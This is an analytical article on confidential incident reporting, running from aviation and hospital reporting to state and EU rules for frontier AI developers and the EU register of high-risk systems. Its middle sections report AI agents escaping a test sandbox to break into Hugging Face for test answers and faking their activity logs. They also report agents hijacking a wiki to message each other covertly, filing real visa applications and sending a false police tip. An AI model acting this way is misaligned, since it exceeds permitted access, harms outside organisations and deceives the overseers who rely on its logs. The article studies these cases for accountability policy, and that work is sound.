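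Some people file for reasons other than self-protection. In 2018 AOPA, the American pilots' association, said that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with rule-breaking. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason people don't report, and it persists even when only the reporter could know who filed.

Confidentiality alone is not enough to make a reporting system work. NASA also runs a close copy of the aviation system for American railways, but Wei and Heim found that only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined. Some of them later left because they thought it was ineffective.

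The reports' effect on flight safety is harder to establish. NASA credits them with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary talk and activity in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight. NASA has also sent more than 8,150 alerts about hazards to organisations that could fix them. But it calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable", and Reynard wrote thirty years earlier that nobody can document an event that didn't happen.

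As with crash and device reports, the number filed can't show how often things go wrong, and the FAA generally advises against using the data for trends. In a separate reporting programme for air charter companies, monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, according to ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). ACSF suggests that flying may have become safer, or that fewer people were bothering to report. Switzerland applies the European regulation, and its aviation regulator, FOCA, attributes a rise in reports since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture.

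From 2001 to 2004, NASA tried to measure incident rates directly by surveying more than 29,000 pilots about how much they had flown and how many incidents they had seen. The amount of flying would have supplied the missing denominator. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that the National Research Council found too many flaws in the survey's design to use it for rates or trends.

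### Trading detail for reports

De-identification makes each report less informative in the hope that people will file more of them. To see when this trade is worthwhile, suppose that learning equals the share of incidents reported, times the share of useful detail left in the reports, times the share of relevant readers who see them.

| Access rule | Incidents reported | Detail kept | Readers reached | Learning |
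|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.18 |
| De-identified release | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Regulator only | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

De-identified release scores higher than open publication because confidentiality triples reporting and removes less than half the detail. With these levels of detail, it scores higher whenever confidentiality raises reporting by more than 1.8 times (0.9 ÷ 0.5). But if a law and a car's own sensors brought in 60% of incidents regardless of what the public could read, open publication would score 0.54 (0.6 × 0.9), and hiding the names would only lose information. This is one reason a rule that works for pilots' mistakes may be wrong for robotaxi crashes.

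The regulator-only rule scores lower than de-identified release because it reaches too few of the relevant readers. It would have to reach half of them to match. The warning from the near miss before TWA 514 also reached too few people, because the crew told their airline what had happened and the warning went no further. But the formula undervalues regulators, since one reader who can ground an aircraft may prevent more harm than a thousand who can't, and it leaves out accountability.

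The choice between open and de-identified release depends most on the share of incidents that are reported, which is usually the input people know least about. Measuring it requires a separate estimate of how many incidents happened. Researchers have done this for aircraft collisions with wildlife, and Wei and Heim cite their estimate that 91% of these collisions reached the FAA's reporting systems. A bird strike can leave a dent that several people may notice, but a misheard instruction leaves no visible damage, so nobody knows even roughly what share of misheard instructions are reported.

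The loss of detail is easier to judge, because anyone can read a published report and see what is missing. The loss also depends on policy. Until 1995, NASA removed even the make and model of the aircraft, which must have made some equipment problems hard to spot. As for reach, NASA's monthly newsletter of excerpts gets more than 1.5 million reads a year, but that figure doesn't measure how many pilots read it. The value of 1 in the table is certainly too generous.

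### Privileged reports in American hospitals

A pilot who reports a mistake worries mainly about the regulator, but a hospital also has to consider that an injured patient's lawyer might obtain its account of what went wrong. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 therefore makes certain reports privileged, so a court generally cannot force anyone to hand them over.

To get this protection, a hospital prepares the report for a patient safety organisation, a body listed by the federal health department. These organisations collect reports from many hospitals, look for patterns and send back advice. The privilege covers the report and the organisation's analysis, but not the patient's medical record or documents that the hospital keeps separately for other reasons, including those it needs for compulsory reports to regulators. A judge can order disclosure in some criminal cases,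 and the providers identified in a report can agree to release it.

Suppose an AI scribe, which drafts a doctor's notes from a recorded conversation, leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. Another doctor prescribes penicillin and the patient has a severe reaction. In a review prepared for its patient safety organisation, the hospital finds that the scribe left allergies out of nine other notes that month. The patient's lawyer can obtain the faulty note and question both doctors, but generally can't obtain the review. Other hospitals may get a warning based on the review, with the names removed.

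The patient may therefore never learn that the error was part of a pattern. McGregor proposes this trade for AI companies that fear litigation, and Congress has accepted it for hospitals. The Act protects health care providers, though, so the scribe's developer usually could not claim the privilege for its own investigation.

### Reporting AI errors in hospitals

In August 2026 ECRI, the patient safety non-profit, asked American clinicians and hospitals to report errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. ECRI has run a confidential channel for problems with medical technology since 1972, and *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes how the channel will handle AI. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report and follow up with the hospital. They do more than NASA's analysts, who may question the reporter but are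 not allowed to check the story with anyone else.

If ECRI finds a wider risk, it sends an alert to manufacturers, hospital leaders and regulators such as the FDA. The original reports stay confidential, and ECRI has not announced a public database like NASA's, so a patient would depend on the hospital to act on the alert. ECRI also runs a patient safety organisation, which has analysed more than 8 million reports. The AI channel operates alongside it, so a hospital that wants the legal privilege should probably check which of the two it is reporting to.

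ECRI also surveyed 124 hospital managers responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% confirmed that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure. Pennic describes them in one place as unsure whether any error had occurred, and in another as unsure whether one had reached a patient. These percentages are shares of managers, so they don't measure how often the software errs.

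As their uncertainty suggests, confidentiality can't help doctors report AI errors they don't recognize. Accascina knew that he had entered the wrong airspace, but a doctor may miss an AI error or attribute it to something else. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani of the hospital group MedStar Health describes simulations in which doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the doctors missed it. If that held in practice, doctors could report at most 25% of such errors, even if none of them were afraid to report.

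MedStar lets staff mark a safety report as involving AI. Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" for the reason above, and is working towards regular tests of each tool. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a similar mark to its reports and has some of them reviewed by clinicians who understand AI. It has also opened an inbox for problems that don't seem to be about safety. Both hospital groups will learn about their own tools this way, but another hospital that uses the same scribe won't hear about a problem unless somebody passes it on.

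A national registry could do that, and the federal government once planned one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the health department to work with patient safety organisations on a common way to identify clinical errors caused by AI, and on specifications for a central repository of harmful incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the order has since been rescinded. Pennic reports that health care still has no central, standard way to track these errors. ECRI's channel is the nearest substitute, but it is voluntary and depends on hospitals that often can't tell whether AI was involved.

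### SAFE, a proposed exchange for AI security incidents

Researchers have suggested copying the aviation system for AI since at least 2022, when Turri and Dzombak argued in *Why We Need to Know More* that confidential submissions would bring in first-hand accounts from developers. In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed a similar system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It would collect confidential reports of security incidents and near misses involving AI, with a focus on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

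The Open Secure AI Alliance, a project of the non-profit Linux Foundation, has proposed SAFE, but nobody runs it yet. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the alliance launched on 27 July with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote much of the draft. In September the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

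Under the draft, members would report cases in which an AI system broke into someone else's system, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. Believing that the target was only a simulation would be no excuse for silence. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the timetable:

- Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible.
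- Within four business days, they would send SAFE a confidential first report.
- Within 30 days, they would publish a preliminary factual account "when appropriate".
- Within 90 days, they would provide an update on what they had fixed.

SAFE might publish tests, rules for detecting attacks and advice on responding to them, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Members would also have to preserve evidence such as prompts, logs of the agent's actions and credentials. That evidence would make the reports far more detailed than a pilot's recollection, but it would also give attackers a reason to target the records, as experts warned Pustozerova and colleagues.

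The alliance presents NASA's system as its model, but the two are less alike than this suggests. The Linux Foundation describes the NASA system as analysing "flight accidents", and an Nvidia executive told Axios that the software surrounding an agent is like a flight recorder. NASA's system uses no flight recorders, and NASA forwards accident reports elsewhere with the names attached. An AI agent's break-in to another company's computers is more like an accident than a near miss, because the harm has already happened. SAFE would therefore grant confidentiality to a kind of event that is not kept confidential in aviation.

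SAFE also lacks the incentive that pilots have to report, because it offers companies no formal legal protection, and the debate over safe harbours for frontier developers is unresolved. The alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats, and another Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". Wei and Heim are more doubtful that the aviation model suits AI, because competing developers have been reluctant to share technical details and the harms cross many industries. A reader of Accascina's article added that air traffic controllers can see a plane without waiting for the pilot's report, while outsiders often can't see what an AI company's agent has done. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

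### Should companies be anonymous too?

Critics of confidential reporting can fairly object that it protects companies as well as individuals. NASA (2023) states that it removes the names of both companies and people. A passenger can read about an exhausted crew in the public database but can't find out which airline scheduled their shifts.

Aviation has a good reason to keep the airline, route and date out of confidential reports. These details could easily reveal who the pilot was, and the airline could then punish the pilot for exposing it. Anonymous reports also do not replace other scrutiny. Airlines must still file every report that other rules require, the FAA can act on violations it discovers independently, and the National Transportation Safety Board names the airline in its accident investigations.

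The reply is weaker for AI. Under SAFE, the reporter would usually be the company itself, so there may be no vulnerable employee to protect. There are also fewer public investigations to rely on. And readers often need the company's name to act on a report. A hospital can do little about an AI scribe that omits patients' allergies if the report doesn't say which scribe it is. The FDA's device reports name the product and its maker but protect the patient's identity. A public AI database could protect the nurse or doctor who reported the problem in the same way.

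Accascina proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public by default. Any exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company could correct mistakes and point out real dangers in publication, but it could not decide alone whether to publish. He also notes that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, because governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers". Without a neutral body to decide when publication is "appropriate", members could end up choosing which of their own failures to make public.

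## Incident reports from frontier AI developers

SAFE would depend on voluntary reports, but California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report some incidents. New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. The reports go to governments, which keep them confidential. The 2026 cases in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems tested the existing rules.

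### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "critical safety incidents", and Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
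- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone suffers harm. New York has adopted the same four kinds. Its law treats a risk as catastrophic if one incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

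According to the text of SB 53 on the legal database Counsel Stack, a developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports.

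These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office may share them with the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but must first consider trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) notes that even lawmakers may receive redacted versions. From 2027, the office must also produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
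|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Already applies |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Can the public request the report? | No | No | No | Confidentiality rules apply |
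| First anonymised summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 | None required |

New York's governor signed an amendment to the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. Under the amended Act, the reporting period starts when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. A large developer that fails to report an incident could pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

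All three state laws require the agency to send the yearly summary to the governor and the legislature, but none requires the agency to publish it. California and Illinois do not list the summary as an exempt record, so the public should be able to obtain it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is worded more loosely and exempts "any report" that the office transmits to another governmental entity. This seems to refer to incident reports, but a cautious official could read it to include the summary.

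Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", meaning those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Makers of high-risk systems have separate duties. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines of roughly two to 15 days depending on the harm, according to *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026). Article 55 places the reports under the Act's confidentiality rules and does not provide for a public summary.

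### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents running on those models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack with its own testing. OpenAI made the connection within days and issued a public statement, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed them to carry out. About 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

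California received no mandatory report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion.

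The remaining question is deception. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI's test measured hacking, so KQED's explanation that the law excludes this kind of evaluation is too broad. The outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. California could still answer that the episode did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk. But Snow testified before the investigators published that finding, and the question deserved a second look.

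Californians would have learned little even about a reportable breach. A journalist's records request would have failed. Sometime in 2027, the state's summary might have included a line such as "One developer reported that models under test had entered another company's systems." Because there are so few frontier developers, the office would also have to keep its descriptions vague to avoid identifying the company.

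Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the law works. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Until the first summary appears, outsiders can't tell whether a lack of news means that there were no incidents, that none met the threshold, or that companies failed to report those that did.

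### What the EU received

OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) argues that the answer is unclear, because the breach didn't obviously cause any of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

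The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office included Anthropic because one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations. The office has had enforcement powers since August, so it can press for answers in a way that California's emergency office did not.

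The public has seen little of this exchange and knows that reports exist mainly because spokespeople confirmed them to journalists. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The law requires reporting without undue delay, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI complied without knowing the date.

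The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third event, the RubyGems incident, although the two were in contact about it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). This doesn't prove a violation, since the Act is vague about how serious an event must be to require a report. Hennis thinks the wiki case also fell below that threshold, which would mean OpenAI formally reported it without being required to.

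### What companies disclosed voluntarily

In October 2026 Anthropic published an account of unintended actions its models had taken during testing. Hoefer describes two of them. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

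In the other case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. If the tip had been a reportable incident in California, the 15-day reporting period would have started only when Anthropic discovered it, and the company would probably have met the deadline. Slow detection doesn't make a report late under either California's rule or NHTSA's crash order, so a useful public record needs separate dates for the event, its discovery and the notice to those affected.

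Neither episode injured anyone or came close to a catastrophe, so no state law would have required a report, and both would be hard to fit under the EU's definition. A yearly anonymised summary would also have left out the company's name, the agencies involved and the dates, which were the most useful details. Because Anthropic named the Philadelphia police as the recipient, journalists could ask them for their side, and readers learned that the police thought the company had been too slow.

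Other disclosures were less voluntary than they look:

| Event | How the public first learned of it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI identified its own models days later |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Reuters reported it on 4 September | The takeover began in the spring, and company leaders had known for weeks |
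| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside lab's test | *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment | Nearly two months |
| Anthropic's model files visa applications | Anthropic published it in October | The filings were in May and August |
| Anthropic's model sends a false police tip | Anthropic published it in October | The tip was in July |

In three of the five cases, someone outside the company forced it to respond. These are only the cases that became known. An agent that breaks into a company with good security staff will probably be caught, but one that submits a form to a busy office may be mistaken for an ordinary nuisance.

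Developers can also be slow to tell governments about incidents. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had got into a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI has said that the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting such behaviour during training, evaluation and deployment, and in September it promised a framework within weeks. That description is fair, but a company doesn't need an industry standard to tell a website's owner that the company's agents have been using the site.

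### Proposals for better reporting

GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026. Most of them address something that went wrong in the Hugging Face case:

1. Include near misses in mandatory reporting.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that a company can't decide whether to allow one.
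4. Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator. Hugging Face announced an attack before OpenAI had recognised its own models in it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

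The reports would go to governments, and other developers would receive the lessons. None of the seven recommends publishing the reports, so the public would benefit mainly through safer products and whatever investigators chose to release.

OpenAI has moved part of the way towards the second recommendation. According to Goryachev, who writes a blog on AI, it asked California's lawmakers on 22 August to extend SB 53 to cover the monitoring of models during training and evaluation. It had opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stronger bill that would have required annual outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

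The White House has started building its own reporting process. In October its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a channel to federal officials. The next day, NIST and two federal security agencies published voluntary guidance. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and near misses have a separate category.

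This definition is much broader than California's. Hoefer thinks it fits the visa applications, and it would almost certainly fit the Hugging Face breach. The guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs and a root-cause analysis, while California's form calls for a short statement. But the reports would go to government agencies, so the public would see only what those agencies decided to release.

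A federal process could even reduce what the states receive. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of its own reporting rule, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. That standard doesn't have to require developers to report to California. New York has a similar clause, but developers that use it must send the state copies of their federal reports. It would be wise for California to add the same condition, because otherwise it could receive no reports to include in its yearly summary.

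The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, argues that all of this focuses on too few companies. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo on New York's law, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that the law identifies models by the computing power used to train them. But an agent built on a smaller model may be more dangerous if it has more autonomy and better tools. A developer that releases a model's weights publicly also can't see what people do with the copies. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could power a self-spreading computer worm, and no frontier developer would necessarily have known about such an attack.

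Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents, along with common standards, less burdensome ways to report and strong rules on conflicts of interest. They focus on who reports and how, and leave open how much the public would see. Independent reporters would help even if reports were confidential, because a regulator could compare a developer's account with one from the organisation that the developer's agent had entered.

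Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already share information privately about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, under an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how the agreement is used unclear. The forum's own *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that information should reach "the right sets of actors". Those actors surely include a company whose systems an AI agent might enter next, but such a company is unlikely to be a member of the forum.

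### Is the secrecy justified?

Security is the best reason to withhold part of a report, but it applies to the method of an attack, which California's form barely asks about. A sentence like "On 9 July, models under internal evaluation entered another company's systems" (an invented date) would not help an attacker. Yet the exemption in SB 53 covers that sentence as fully as it would cover a technical appendix.

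Encouraging candour is a weaker reason for keeping reports confidential here than it was for pilots, because the law requires companies to report, although confidentiality may still make their reports franker. The exemption in California's SB 53 also does little to ease companies' fear of lawsuits. It prevents members of the public from obtaining a report by requesting it, but nothing in the reporting section makes the report privileged in court. Such a privilege, which the Patient Safety Act gives hospitals, might make companies more honest.

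There are ways to encourage candour without keeping an incident's existence secret from the public. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. The European Commission's reporting template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

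An ongoing investigation can justify delaying disclosure. Early accounts are often wrong, and California's attorney general, who is investigating the Hugging Face breach, may not want witnesses to read each other's accounts. But OpenAI's apology to Australia shows how easily "we are still investigating" becomes a reason to tell nobody. A deadline for a short preliminary notice, with corrections allowed later, would solve most of these problems. SB 53 already lets developers amend their reports.

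Publicity also seems to have had a benefit that confidential reporting would not have had. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers looked for similar incidents and found some that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Some of those developers might have found them anyway, but a confidential report to a California office would not have given them a reason to look.

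The harder problem is that a published report is still the company's own account. OpenAI set the terms of the METR and Redwood investigation and limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their findings about the agents are valuable, but they can't show "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it", which Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI calls an open question.

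Publishing every report submitted to California wouldn't answer the question either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* says an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Much of this is too sensitive to post online. It would be sensible to publish the basic facts quickly, including the company's name and the three dates, and to give the logs to an independent investigator who publishes the conclusions.

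Illinois comes closest to this. From 2028, the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, give it the unredacted material it reasonably needs, and publish a redacted copy of its report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's requirements on safety planning and disclosure, including its published procedures for handling incidents. The auditor doesn't have to reconstruct any particular incident, so it could approve the procedures without finding out what happened in May.

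## The European Union's register of high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act requires companies to register certain "high-risk" AI systems in a database before they go on sale, whereas incident reports are written only after something has gone wrong. The European Commission, the EU's executive, will run the database, and anyone will be able to read most of the entries. The database will mostly show which systems exist and who is responsible for them.

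The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk: those with sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, including hiring, education, policing and border control, and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database confirm that only Annex III systems have to be registered. A program that finds tumours and is high-risk only because it is a medical device will not appear in the database.

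The European Commission's *Article 49* page gives the current rules on who registers:

- The provider, usually the company that developed the system, registers itself and the system before putting it on the market.
- A provider that decides its Annex III system is not high-risk must register that system too.
- Public bodies register their use of a high-risk system. Private users may do so voluntarily, according to the Act's explanatory notes, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.
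- Systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and gas supply, go into national registers. Article 49 does not say who may read those.

The register will probably contain few entries for some time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its own decision that the standards were available, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Parliament and national governments insisted on fixed dates.

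The drafting of the delay leaves it unclear when registration becomes mandatory. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration duty is in Article 49, which is in Section 5, so it formally kept its old date of August 2026. However, the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in Section 1, and until it applies a company could argue that it has nothing to register. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act as a whole treat registration as one of the duties for high-risk systems, which start in December 2027 for Annex III systems.

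Some older systems may never appear in the register. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before the new date and doesn't significantly change its design, the high-risk rules do not apply to it or to copies sold later. Older systems meant for public authorities still have to comply by August 2030.

### Registering a hiring system and a border system

Suppose a Belgian company sells an AI system that ranks job applicants, and a public hospital in Portugal uses it to shortlist nurses. Suppose also that another company sells a border agency a system that analyses travellers' voices for signs of deception. Springlex's copy of Annex III lists "polygraphs or similar tools" among the uses in migration and border control.

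Tallow proves its identity, fills in an online form, and uploads its instructions for use and a declaration that SiftWell meets the Act's requirements. The hospital then links to Tallow's entry and adds its own. Norrin and the border agency fill in shorter forms in a restricted section, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the fields, and Article 49 determines which ones the restricted section omits.

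| Information | SiftWell | VeriVoice |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's name and contact details | Public | Restricted |
| Product name and purpose | Public | Restricted |
| Whether it is on sale, withdrawn or recalled | Public | Restricted |
| Countries where it is available | Public | Restricted |
| Data it uses and its basic logic | Public | Not in the register |
| Declaration of conformity and instructions for use | Public | Not in the register |
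| Public body that uses it | Public | Restricted |
| Summaries of expected effects on rights and privacy | Public | Not in the register |
| Incidents | No field | No field |

A nurse rejected by the hospital could learn from the register that it uses SiftWell, what information SiftWell considers, and which risks to applicants' rights the hospital foresaw. A traveller questioned by border guards could not learn from the register that VeriVoice exists. If a private clinic had rejected the nurse, she would find Tallow's entry but probably not one from the clinic. She would have to rely on the clinic to tell her that it uses the software, as the Act separately requires it to do.

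The register has no field for test results, but the instructions for use partly make up for this because Article 13 of the Act requires them to state the level of accuracy against which the provider tested the system. Readers would see Tallow's accuracy figure, but not the applications it used in the test. They would also have to take the figure largely on trust, because the Commission asks only providers of biometric systems for a certificate from an outside assessor.

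Companies may also test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them, and must register those trials. According to the European Commission's *Article 71* page, only the Commission and market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, can read these entries unless the company agrees to publish them. The entries regulators see contain a summary of the trial plan and a note if the trial was suspended or ended, but no results, according to Statewatch's *Annex II*, which reproduces the fields.

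### Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk

Some systems whose uses are listed in Annex III pose little risk. For example, hiring software that only converts CVs into a standard format might qualify for the Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The provider itself decides whether its system is exempt, and the original Act required it to register an exempt system and briefly explain why the exemption applied.

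In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this registration. *AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, describes a letter in which 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals, including EDRi, opposed the change. They argued that it would turn the Act into a form of self-regulation and make risky systems harder for regulators to find. They also pointed out that the Commission estimated savings of only about €100 per company.

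The final Omnibus kept the registration requirement, calling it "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, but deleted two fields. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider a system exempt or list the countries where they offer it. They must still give the system's purpose and status, and the legal condition they rely on for the exemption.

Lawmakers justify the shorter form on the grounds that an exempt system should pose no significant risk, and that the provider must still write a full assessment, which national authorities can request. The assessment is also more informative than a summary would be. But the public can't request it, and a provider that has already written it could summarise it in minutes, so the shorter form must save very little time.

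Two registered programs might both claim to perform a narrow procedural task, one described as "converts CVs into a standard format" and the other as "removes unsuitable applications". The second claim is plainly doubtful, and a regulator could ask for the assessment. If the maker had written "organises applications" instead, the problem would be much harder to notice. The deleted summary would have made the company explain its claim in public. Because the list of countries was also deleted, a Polish regulator looking for doubtful exemptions can no longer use the register to identify the systems on sale in Poland.

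### The restricted section for police and border systems

Statewatch, which monitors European policing and border policy, argues in *Automating Authority* that treating the techniques used to investigate crime or control migration as state secrets "simply increases impunity". The group expects marginalised and racialised people to suffer most from these systems, and those people would have few ways to find out which system had affected them.

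Statewatch also obtained a document about lobbying by the European Clearing Board, an informal group that senior police officers set up. According to the document, the board brought about important changes to national governments' position on the Act, including exceptions for the police from "mandatory publishing" of their AI systems. Europe's police chiefs had openly asked for exemptions in May 2022, but Statewatch describes that statement as part of a broader, otherwise secret effort.

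Police and border agencies can reply that publication would help people evade detection. A smuggler who knew that the agency used VeriVoice might obtain a copy and rehearse his answers until the software classified them as truthful. The agencies can also reply that national authorities still have access to the information withheld from the public. These authorities are data protection regulators or bodies that meet similar conditions of independence.

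The first reply is a good reason to withhold the product's name. It is a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a border agency analyses travellers' voices, which would help a smuggler much less. The second reply is less convincing because the regulators' entries omit the system's data and logic, its instructions for use, and the summary of its effects on people's rights. Fear of smugglers can't explain these omissions, since the regulators' copy is confidential. A regulator can demand documents from the provider, but a fuller entry would help it decide when to do so.

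Entries contain even less information for police systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. Unlike public entries, these restricted entries need not state which exemption the provider relies on. The authority would see a name, a purpose and a status, but not why the safeguards don't apply.

Graded access would suit this section better. The public could see the agency, the general purpose and a redacted summary of the effects on rights, while regulators could see everything. This change wouldn't cover every border system soon. According to the Commission's answers on the Act, the Act will apply only from 31 December 2030 to AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems that were in service before August 2027. These systems include shared migration and policing databases.

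### Serious incidents go to the authorities

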